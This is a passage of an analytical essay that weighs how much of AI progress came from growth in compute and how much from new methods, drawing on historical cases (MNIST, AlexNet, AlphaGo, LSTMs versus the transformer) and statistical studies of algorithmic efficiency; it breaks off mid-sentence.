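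Asking what share of the gain came from compute is different from asking what would have happened without the growth in compute, and the two questions can have very different answers.

In the example with 10.5 orders of progress, only 1.3 orders would have remained without the growth in compute, a loss of 88 percent. Without the new method, 7 orders would have remained, a loss of 34 percent. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because both include the progress that depended on compute and the method together. Counterfactual losses therefore can't be read directly as shares of the progress.

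The answer also depends on which achievement is being explained. Suppose that a useful chatbot requires nine orders of magnitude of progress. Compute alone supplies seven and the method alone 1.3, so both are necessary, even though the Shapley split is 77 percent compute and 23 percent method. A product that requires only six orders would have arrived on compute alone. The transformer could therefore be necessary, at a given date, for strong language models but not for weak ones.

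Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, makes a related point in *The Hardware Lottery*. She thinks most breakthroughs in computer science need many things to go right and can fail for lack of any one of them. She calls this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. If she is right, showing that compute was necessary doesn't show that methods weren't, and "main cause" may be the wrong thing to look for.

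All the figures above compare the new method with one particular old one, usually an LSTM. But if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have improved the LSTMs of 2016 or found something else. The loss from removing an invention is its advantage over the best available substitute, which may be much smaller than its advantage over its predecessor. Dividing credit between compute and the transformer therefore cannot settle the strong claim that the methods were replaceable, because that claim depends on how good the substitute would have been.

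### More compute, more methods

All of this arithmetic treats compute and methods as separate inputs. In reality each influenced the other.

Researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more of it lets them run more experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much they used. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and for each one added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the original publication. A quarter used a negligible amount, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

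For the remaining innovations, compute use grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38). The computing power a dollar bought grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. The growth in compute use does not by itself show that methods depend on compute, because researchers with bigger machines may run bigger experiments whether or not they have to.

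Barnett's other result suggests that they often didn't have to. About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 GPUs, a leading AI chip of 2023, which fit in a single server. Researchers under a real cap would have found ways to use less compute, so these figures probably overstate what it would have prevented. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because publications rarely report failed experiments and Barnett did not count later studies that tested whether an idea still worked at a larger scale.

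The transformer is one of the entries on his list that needed little compute. He estimates that training all the models for the original publication took $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. This is about 80 times the compute used to train AlexNet, but a laboratory in 2012 could have supplied it by running a few dozen of AlexNet's graphics cards for about a month. Even allowing for many unreported trials, a shortage of raw compute probably didn't keep researchers from finding the transformer earlier. They may still have lacked a reason to look, since nobody was yet planning runs big enough to need it.

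Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* offers a different reason to think that compute leads to new methods. A researcher testing a new idea has to beat a baseline that others have tuned for years. A poor choice of settings can hide a twofold gain at the scale of the test, but if the gain is a thousandfold, even a clumsy version beats the baseline. In the paper's example, the world reaches 2026 without the transformer. A badly built transformer might then be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and the discovery would still be hard to miss. As compute grows, researchers therefore need less insight to notice a scale-dependent method.

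This supports the strong claim a good deal, because it suggests that compute growth would eventually have revealed the transformer or something like it. But the argument is based on the shape of the curves, not on data about how people discover things. A large advantage makes an idea easy to recognise once somebody has built it, but someone still has to think of building it.

### Which ideas the hardware favours

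The kind of chips available also influences which methods succeed. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network itself, since most of the methods behind its later success were in place by 1989. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications at once, and general-purpose processors were badly suited to this because they moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Attempts to build special chips in the 1980s and 1990s failed for lack of a market. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and film graphics, were good at this kind of arithmetic. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats. Google used 16,000 processor cores for this in 2012, and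 a year later another team used two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software also mattered. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which were designed for manipulating logical expressions and were awkward for building neural networks. Hooker thinks this partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

This history partly supports the compute explanation, since the ideas were old and the machines had changed. But a simple count of FLOP doesn't explain it well. Four GPUs replaced sixteen thousand processor cores, which can do a great deal of arithmetic, because the GPUs did the right kind of arithmetic efficiently. The machines also helped only the ideas that suited them. Hooker describes capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but slow down sharply on GPUs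 and other chips built around multiplying large tables of numbers. She does not insist that they would have succeeded on other hardware, and she admits that this is hard to know for any idea.

The transformer was lucky in this lottery because it consists largely of such multiplications. Its success has since affected the hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion, that might be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence chip makers in turn, because software that exploits a new kind of chip creates a market for it. An advantage that began as luck can grow this way, which makes it harder to compare the transformer fairly with its rivals today. Comparing designs by FLOP removes differences in speed, but not the benefit of the years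 people have spent tuning the transformer.

### Methods that make budgets worth spending

Methods also affected how much compute developers could use. Sanderson and colleagues see parallel training as the transformer's key benefit because it lets developers use more of the compute available to them. A company can keep ten thousand chips in use much more easily when training a transformer than when training an LSTM.

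The exponents suggest a second effect, that extra spending on compute improves transformers more than LSTMs. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with the LSTM's fitted exponent of 0.067, and about 1,700 times with the transformer's 0.093. These numbers again extrapolate far beyond a small experiment. If they are even roughly right, budgets that made sense for transformers would have been much harder to justify for LSTMs, and part of the compute growth since 2018 resulted from the new design.

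Ho and colleagues' main estimate credits the transformer only with saving compute, and they write that this could understate its contribution if it also served as "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute". None of the shares above include that effect, because they all take the seven orders of magnitude of compute growth as given. If the transformer attracted the investment, it deserves credit for part of that growth, but compute deserves some of the transformer's credit if its growth would have produced the transformer anyway.

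Ho and colleagues point out that better algorithms and larger scale have tended to arrive together, often in the same model, so their effects are hard to separate statistically using data on published models. Separating them requires either examining the order of events closely or running experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

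## The historical record up to 2018

If compute was the only thing missing before 2012, old methods should have worked once researchers ran them on faster machines. That is close to what happened in image recognition. Language is harder to judge because faster machines and the transformer arrived within a few years of each other.

### A plain network on a graphics card

By 2010 the best programs for reading handwritten digits had become complicated. Some combined several kinds of classifier, and others trained a network one layer at a time before training it as a whole. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this complexity was necessary by training fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before, with ordinary backpropagation. The best network, with five hidden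 layers and 12 million parameters, misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST, the standard test, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods.

The four-digit difference could be luck, but a tie would have supported nearly the same conclusion. Many researchers doubted that such deep networks could learn well from backpropagation alone, because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that the networks only needed longer training. Their best network took almost five days to train on a graphics card, which did the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training it on the processor alone would have taken about six months.

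Hinton's list of what had gone wrong before 2012 included badly chosen starting parameters and the wrong non-linearity. In this experiment, Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting parameters at random from one fixed range and used an S-shaped non-linearity from the 1990s, so on this task, at least, the old choices were good enough once the computer was fast.

Compute alone would probably have failed because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, few enough for a network of 12 million parameters to memorise. Before every pass, the team therefore rotated, stretched and sheared all the images and used a technique published in 2003 to add wobbles that imitate an unsteady hand. As a result, the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected methods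 that combined the two to prevail in future. A sequel, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), beat all published MNIST methods by combining the predictions of several such networks.

### AlexNet

ImageNet's photographs were a much harder test than digits, which are small grey images in ten classes. AlexNet was a convolutional network, like the one Yann LeCun had trained on handwritten postcodes in 1989, but far larger. In their 2012 paper, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters, which they had to split between two gaming cards because it didn't fit in one card's memory. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent. The better-known figure of 15.3 percent came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of images. Even the single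 network was far ahead of the runner-up, whose error rate neither of the previous two contests' winners had beaten by more than half a point.

Two of AlexNet's components were recent. One was a simpler non-linearity, the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, it reached a given training error about six times as fast as the older S-shaped function. If that factor held for AlexNet, training with the older function would have taken about a month instead of under a week, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues measured from 2010 on, compute grew sixfold in about fifteen months.

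The other was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that same year. It switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. The obvious substitute for dropout was more labelled photographs. More compute could not easily have replaced it, because without dropout AlexNet memorised its training images, and further passes through the same images would have made this worse.

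AlexNet also needed ImageNet's labels, which no chip could supply. Fei-Fei Li's team had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid online workers to sort them, while most researchers in the field worked on better algorithms and used much smaller data sets. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million of these images, provided by the ImageNet contest, twenty times as many as MNIST has.

Still, image recognition is good evidence for the strong claim. Cireşan's group had also moved on to convolutional networks on graphics cards, and in 2011, a year before AlexNet, it won a traffic-sign recognition contest with fewer errors than the human testers. Two teams using similar chips and the same long-established design reached similar results within about a year. If Krizhevsky had worked on something else, the boom in image recognition would probably have started only slightly later.

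### Go and chess

Go programs needed a new method as well as faster chips. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which allows roughly $10^{360}$ games, against some $10^{124}$ for chess. No growth in compute would make it possible to search them all. Before AlphaGo, the strongest programs played at the level of strong amateurs. They used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that plays many games to the end from the current position and concentrates on the moves that turn out well.

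*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) added two convolutional networks to this search. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a position. The policy network first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million recorded positions. It predicted their moves 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier result. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the value network trained on the outcomes of such games. The training took about a month on 50 GPUs, not counting the time to generate the games.

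DeepMind also measured how extra hardware affected AlphaGo's play, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79 percent of games. AlphaGo rated 2,890 on one machine with 8 GPUs and 3,140 on a cluster with 176. With both networks removed, it fell to 1,457, well below the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, at 1,929. Using 22 times as many GPUs thus added 250 points, while the networks added more than 1,400. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of ideas, because removing the networks also removes the compute used to train them.

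An experiment by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, comes closer to isolating the effect of network design. They trained four networks on the same set of games played by AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. (Residual networks, published in 2015, add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes very deep networks easier to train.) Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600 points. A player with a 600-point lead wins roughly 97 percent of games, so improvements in network design since AlexNet had a large effect even when the training data stayed the same.

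The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but only 3,055 when it played its network's first choice without searching, so its strength depended on tree search as well as the network. An earlier version, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It played on 4 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while its opponent used 48. Training AlphaGo Zero, however, took an exceptional amount of compute.

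AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 more to train the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program full of hand-written rules, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Running a large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's rules, so the lower count doesn't mean that AlphaZero used less compute.

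Fast search and human-written evaluation had been enough for chess, but they had not come close in Go because nobody could write down a good way to judge a position. Learning from games solved that problem. It required both a great deal of compute and a combination of convolution from the 1980s, Monte Carlo tree search from 2006 and, in later versions of AlphaGo, residual networks from 2015.

### Large language models made of LSTMs

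Researchers began training big language models before the transformer existed. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, used eight LSTM layers to read a sentence and eight to write the translation, with 1,024 cells in each layer, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). In the same year, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained an LSTM to predict the next word in a large collection of news text. They lowered the best perplexity of a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. (A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.) The network had just over a billion parameters, about nine times as many as OpenAI's GPT-1 two years later. But about 800 million of them belonged to the table that turns the network's output into probabilities for a vocabulary of some 800,000 words, and the rest of the network was not much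 bigger than GPT-1.

In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google went further with a mixture-of-experts model. They put up to 131,072 small expert networks between two LSTM layers, for a total of 137 billion parameters. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. This comparison makes the LSTM model look stronger than it was, because each word passed through only a few experts, and the largest version did slightly worse than a version half its size. Still, researchers could already see before the transformer that language models improved as they grew.

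The most important idea behind GPT-1, pre-training on unlabelled text, was also in use already. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had tried it with LSTMs in 2015, and three better-known systems followed within a year of each other:

| System | Date | Network | Pre-training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" | April 2017 | One LSTM layer with 4,096 units | 82 million Amazon reviews | 91.8 percent on a test of judging whether film reviews are positive; earlier best 90.2 |
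| ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder | January 2018 | Three LSTM layers with up to 1,150 units | 103 million words of Wikipedia | 18 to 24 percent fewer errors on most of six text classification tasks |
| ELMo, by Matthew Peters and colleagues | February 2018 | Two LSTM layers in each direction with 4,096 units | About 800 million words of news | Best results yet on six language tasks, with 6 to 20 percent fewer errors |

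OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" model got its nickname because one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the model had been trained only to predict the next character. ULMFiT could match a network trained from scratch while using about 100 labelled examples instead of 10,000. GPT models later became famous for larger versions of these effects. Pre-training would therefore still have been developed without the transformer, probably at about the same time. It is less clear how much it could have achieved with LSTMs.

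### How close others came to the transformer

Attention had a long history too. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which one, the slow network, continually rewrites the parameters of the other, the fast network. In one version, the slow network produces two lists of numbers for each input. In today's terms these are a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it adds their product to the fast network's table of parameters $W$:

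$$W_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^T$$

If the fast network then receives a query $q$, it returns

$$W_n q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

This is a sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The transformer computes the same sum, except that it puts the scores through a softmax. Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed out the equivalence in 2021, and *You Could've Invented Transformers* also mentions that these networks anticipated the transformer. The softmax matters because it lets the transformer concentrate almost entirely on one word. It also prevents the transformer from adding up its memory in advance. Schmidhuber's design compresses the whole past into a table of fixed size, so it shares the LSTM's main limitation.

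The transformer's inventors took attention from a more recent source. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation systems that compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. These systems did badly on long sentences, so the three researchers let the network look back at every word of the original while it wrote each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The network still read and wrote one word at a time.

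Other researchers then began to remove the recurrent network. Memory networks, developed at Facebook in 2014 and 2015, stored the sentences of a short story and applied attention several times in a row to find those relevant to a question. Each round resembled a layer of a transformer, but the network computed queries only for the question, whereas a transformer computes them for every word. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google built a network that decided whether one sentence followed from another. It used attention and small feed-forward networks with no recurrence, and it slightly outperformed LSTM-based rivals that had several times as many parameters. Its best version also let the words within each sentence attend to one another. But it only classified pairs of sentences and didn't generate text.

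In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Facebook researchers published ConvS2S, a convolutional translator. It worked in parallel during training, added information about word order to each word, and used attention in every layer of the part that wrote the translation. But each convolution covers only a few neighbouring words, so connecting distant words takes more operations. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, notes that the number of operations grows in proportion to the distance in ConvS2S, and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, a convolutional translator DeepMind published in 2016. The transformer keeps the number constant by replacing the convolutions with attention between all the words, which was most of the remaining difference in design between it and ConvS2S.

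After so many near misses in three years, somebody else would probably have found the design, though it is unclear how soon. But the near misses were less independent than they look. Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both Parikh's paper and the transformer paper, which credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. Shazeer worked on Jozefowicz's language model and the mixture-of-experts LSTM before he proposed the transformer's way of scoring words. Without this group at Google, some of the steps that make the transformer look inevitable would not have happened either. The work in Montreal and at Facebook would have remained, as would a 2016 network from Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata in Edinburgh that combined an LSTM with attention between the words of a single text.

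### The first results against LSTMs

The transformer's first test was translation, where strong rivals already existed. Vaswani and colleagues reported these scores and training costs for single models:

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 26.03 | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2\times10^{20}$ |
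| ConvS2S | 25.16 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ | 40.46 | $1.5\times10^{20}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

The base transformer beat the mixture-of-experts LSTM on German with a sixth of the compute. On French, which had eight times as much training data, the base model scored below all three rivals, but the big model beat them with about a fifth of the mixture-of-experts LSTM's compute. Both comparisons imply a compute-equivalent gain of at least five or six over the best LSTM. (The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.0 in one place and 41.8 in another.)

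Vaswani and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by a standard speed for each type of GPU. The figures therefore include capacity that a network left idle as well as the arithmetic it performed. This is a reasonable measure of the resources used in training, but it does not separate the quality of a design from how well the design suits the hardware.

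The comparison also set a new network with carefully chosen training methods against older networks without them. A year later, another Google team tried to separate the effect of the network's design from that of the training methods. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) started from GNMT and added techniques from newer systems, including attention with several sets of weights, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), and label smoothing (which discourages overconfident predictions). They also rearranged the LSTM layers and changed how they spread training over many chips, and called the result RNMT+. Two members of the team, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had helped to invent the transformer, so the team had no reason to disparage it.

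The improved LSTM scored higher than the big transformer in both translation tests. From English to German, it scored 28.49 BLEU, against 27.94 for the big transformer and 24.67 for GNMT. From English to French, the scores were 41.00, 40.73 and 38.95. Most of the transformer's lead in translation quality had therefore come from techniques that also worked on an LSTM.

The transformer still trained in less GPU time than the improved LSTM, by a factor of at most about two. For German, the LSTM trained for 40 hours on 32 GPUs and the big transformer for 48 hours on 16, so the LSTM took 1.7 times as much GPU time. For French, it took twice as much. But the LSTM used about 18 percent less total arithmetic for German, because it needed slightly less per sentence and made slightly fewer passes through the data.

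This is the best early evidence that the transformer was replaceable, but it has limits. Translation was done one sentence at a time, so an LSTM had little to hold in memory, and all the models had fewer than 400 million parameters. The improved LSTM still relied on attention to look back at the original sentence. It also borrowed from the transformer, which Chen and colleagues say inspired their use of layer normalisation. Without the transformer, LSTM researchers would have had to find such improvements elsewhere. The best results came from hybrids of the two designs, an outcome that doesn't follow from either camp's argument.

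### An LSTM in GPT-1's place

In June 2018, OpenAI moved pre-training from LSTMs to the transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained the model now known as GPT-1 on unlabelled text, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Radford had also led the work on the sentiment neuron, so OpenAI was adding the transformer to an existing research programme. The scale of training had not changed much either. The sentiment neuron's LSTM had trained for a month on four GPUs, and GPT-1 trained for a month on eight.

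*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* also tested how much the transformer mattered by putting an LSTM through the same procedure. The LSTM's average score across tasks was 5.6 points lower than the pre-trained transformer's. A transformer trained only on the labelled examples, without pre-training, scored 14.8 points lower, which put it about nine points below the pre-trained LSTM.

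For GPT-1, pre-training mattered more than the choice of network. The test also put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because it had a single layer of 2,048 units while the transformer had twelve layers, and Radford's team had no reason to tune it as carefully as their own model. But a test this small would miss any advantage that grows with scale. The 5.6-point gap between the two networks could have been much larger or smaller with a thousand times the compute.

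### What one run of history leaves out

The improved LSTM translator had gained nearly four BLEU points over GNMT in German, largely through techniques that nobody had yet combined in a recurrent network. More years of this work might have produced further gains, or the LSTM might have reached its limit. The historical record doesn't show which would have happened, because most language researchers switched to transformers soon after 2017. The transformer's later lead over the LSTM therefore partly reflects the extra research it received.

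Selection bias also distorts the evidence from before 2017. People remember the plain digit recogniser of 2010 because deep networks on graphics cards later succeeded. Histories rarely mention old methods that received new compute and still disappointed. Google's cat-recognising network of 2012 had plenty of compute and trained without labels, but few researchers built on its particular design. A fair test of the compute explanation would count such cases, but nobody has a complete list of them.

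The line from Bahdanau to the transformer looks straight for the same reason. In 2016, a researcher who wanted to get rid of recurrence could choose among convolutions, memory networks, attention and a design called the Neural GPU, which repeatedly updates a whole grid of memory in parallel. Łukasz Kaiser, later one of the transformer's inventors, was working on the Neural GPU. That year he and Samy Bengio published a paper with the title *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*

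## Statistical studies of published models

The result of a single comparison, such as the one between the improved LSTM translator and the transformer, depends heavily on who built the models and how well they tuned them. Statistical studies instead pool many models, using one of two designs.

Least-compute studies choose a fixed score, such as AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and record the least training compute used to reach it each year. If that minimum falls from 100 units to 25 in two years, the compute-equivalent gain from better methods is 4. One-equation studies fit a single formula to the compute, release date and performance of many models. The formula estimates how much performance improves with compute when release date is held constant, and with release date when compute is held constant. These studies count the second estimate as algorithmic progress.

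Least-compute studies need few assumptions but use only the handful of models near the chosen score. One-equation studies use every model, but their results depend on the formula being right.

### Image recognition after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the least compute that image networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained open-source versions of well-known networks on ImageNet and noted when each one reached AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the pictures. They calculated compute by multiplying the arithmetic per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the data. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed half as much arithmetic per pass and 22 times fewer passes.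 The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The figure of 44 depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. The schedule for the size of the training steps mattered more. The standard schedule cut the step size abruptly after 30 passes, and many newer networks matched AlexNet right after that cut. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four, although the networks' final accuracy hardly changed. At the rate they measured, an improvement of that size takes 16 to 32 months.

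The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, halved every 17 months, so the choice of target made little difference in this case. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched the score of a 2014 LSTM system with 61 times less compute, and matched GNMT's score with 9 times less. Because the target scores differ, the ratio of these two figures doesn't measure how much LSTM translators improved. But the gap suggests that they had improved a good deal before the transformer arrived, so crediting the transformer with the full factor of 61 would overstate its contribution.

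Hernandez and Brown thought that their figure of 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress in image recognition. A least-compute study can only start once some model has reached the target score, so it leaves out the advances that made that score possible. Their figure therefore excludes AlexNet's improvement over earlier methods. They guessed that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. This omission also matters for the transformer, because its defenders credit it with making new things possible as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones.

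Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80 percent of the rise. They considered the 25-fold figure an underestimate, so they did not conclude that compute had mattered more.

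Erdil and Besiroglu applied the one-equation design to ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated that compute needs halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain of about 650, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 44. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, so the studies are consistent, but they leave the rate very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu found algorithms roughly as important as compute. Ho and colleagues summarise the shares Erdil and Besiroglu found as 25 to 70 percent for algorithms, 30 to 55 percent for compute and 10 to 30 percent for data.

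This is consistent with the history of image recognition, where the strong claim has its best historical support, because the two kinds of evidence cover different events. An old design started the boom in 2012, while the statistical studies measure later progress, when researchers introduced residual networks and many smaller improvements.

### The 22,000-fold gain in language models

The study behind the best-known figure for language models is also a one-equation study. Ho and colleagues gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on at least one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 variants of their formula and kept one that predicted held-out models well:

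$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y (Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $Y$ the year of publication. The loss falls as $N$ or $D$ grows. The two exponential factors also make it fall with time, as if each later model had more parameters and data than it does.

Progress halves the data needed for a given result every $(\beta/\beta_y)\ln 2$ years and the parameters needed every $(\alpha/\alpha_y)\ln 2$ years. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_y = 0.036$, which gives a halving time of about nine months for data. Their estimates for parameters, $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\alpha_y = 0.004$, give about twelve years. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add, and compute needs halve roughly every 8.7 months.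 The paper's own figure is 8.4 months, the median over many resamplings of its dataset, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Neither $\alpha_y$ nor $\beta_y$ differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resamplings, one rises when the other falls, so only their combined effect is fairly stable. It would therefore be rash to conclude that nearly all the progress came from using data better. The formula also cannot separate better methods from better training texts, so "algorithmic progress" includes both.

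Ho and colleagues published a version with somewhat different numbers at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. Their preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months (90 percent interval 3.3 to 11.3), and pooling the variants gives 7.5 months. Halving every 7.5 months for nine years yields the 22,000-fold gain. The data set starts in 2012, but this extrapolation covers only 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model whose compute they knew dates from 2014.

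Small changes in the halving time change the nine-year gain a lot. The first version's 8.4 months would give a gain of 7,400, and the conference version's 6.1 months would give about 210,000. The pooled interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. A halving time of 22.5 months would give a gain of only 28, and 1.7 months would give an absurd gain of more than $10^{19}$. Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the fast end. The figure of 22,000 is therefore a rough central guess.

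The growth in compute is uncertain too. The text of the conference version puts it at about a million-fold, while a chart shows 17-million-fold.

In Ho and colleagues' Shapley analysis, the share of improvement due to algorithms shrinks over time. It is about 44 percent between a 2012 RNN and a 2016 LSTM, and between 5 and 13 percent between a 2018 transformer and three later ones (GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher). They think the most likely reason is that compute growth sped up around 2018. They saw no clear sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer, although they could not have detected a modest change with their data.

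### Two estimates for the transformer

To isolate the transformer, Ho and colleagues added a factor to the formula that lowers the loss by a fixed percentage if a model is a transformer. The sample had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The two versions of the paper give different results:

| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (90% interval 3.8 to 6.9) |
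| Compute-equivalent gain at $10^{25}$ FLOP | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP | 6.6 (95% interval 3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 (90% interval 4.2 to 19.5) |
| Share of the total algorithmic gain | 20% | 23% |

The conference version's summary still gives a range of 3 to 46, apparently left over from the first version. Either way, the transformer contributed roughly as much as two years of average progress.

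The increase in compute needed to match such a cut in loss depends on the scaling exponent. If matching a 5.4 percent cut takes 9.6 times the compute, the exponent is about 0.025, half the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for transformers. With their exponent, matching the same cut would take only about three times the compute.

The fixed percentage is also an assumption. It leaves little room for a gain that grows steeply with scale, so the table shows almost the same gain at $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ho and colleagues didn't control for passage length, and they note that tests on longer passages might favour transformers more. Their estimate also compares transformers with an average of the other models in the sample, many of which were small research models. The strong claim depends instead on the best substitute that researchers could have built.

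One of the study's checks removed the transformers and estimated how fast the other designs had improved. This could have addressed the strong claim more directly, but it cut the data roughly in half, and the conference version's 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from minus 11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so the data can't show whether recurrent networks were improving quickly, slowly or at all.

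### Newer and higher estimates

Two studies from December 2025 estimated much faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, and other colleagues, combines scores from many tests into one scale of capability, making old and new models easier to compare. Its main method gives a sixfold gain per year, a simpler regression gives 20-fold, and a least-compute analysis gives about tenfold, with individual estimates between 2 and 400. Aaron Scher's least-compute study of recent language models found a median gain of 16-fold a year. His overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Ho lists the results of both studies in a review for Epoch AI's newsletter.

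Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a conclusion much friendlier to the compute view. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their formula is

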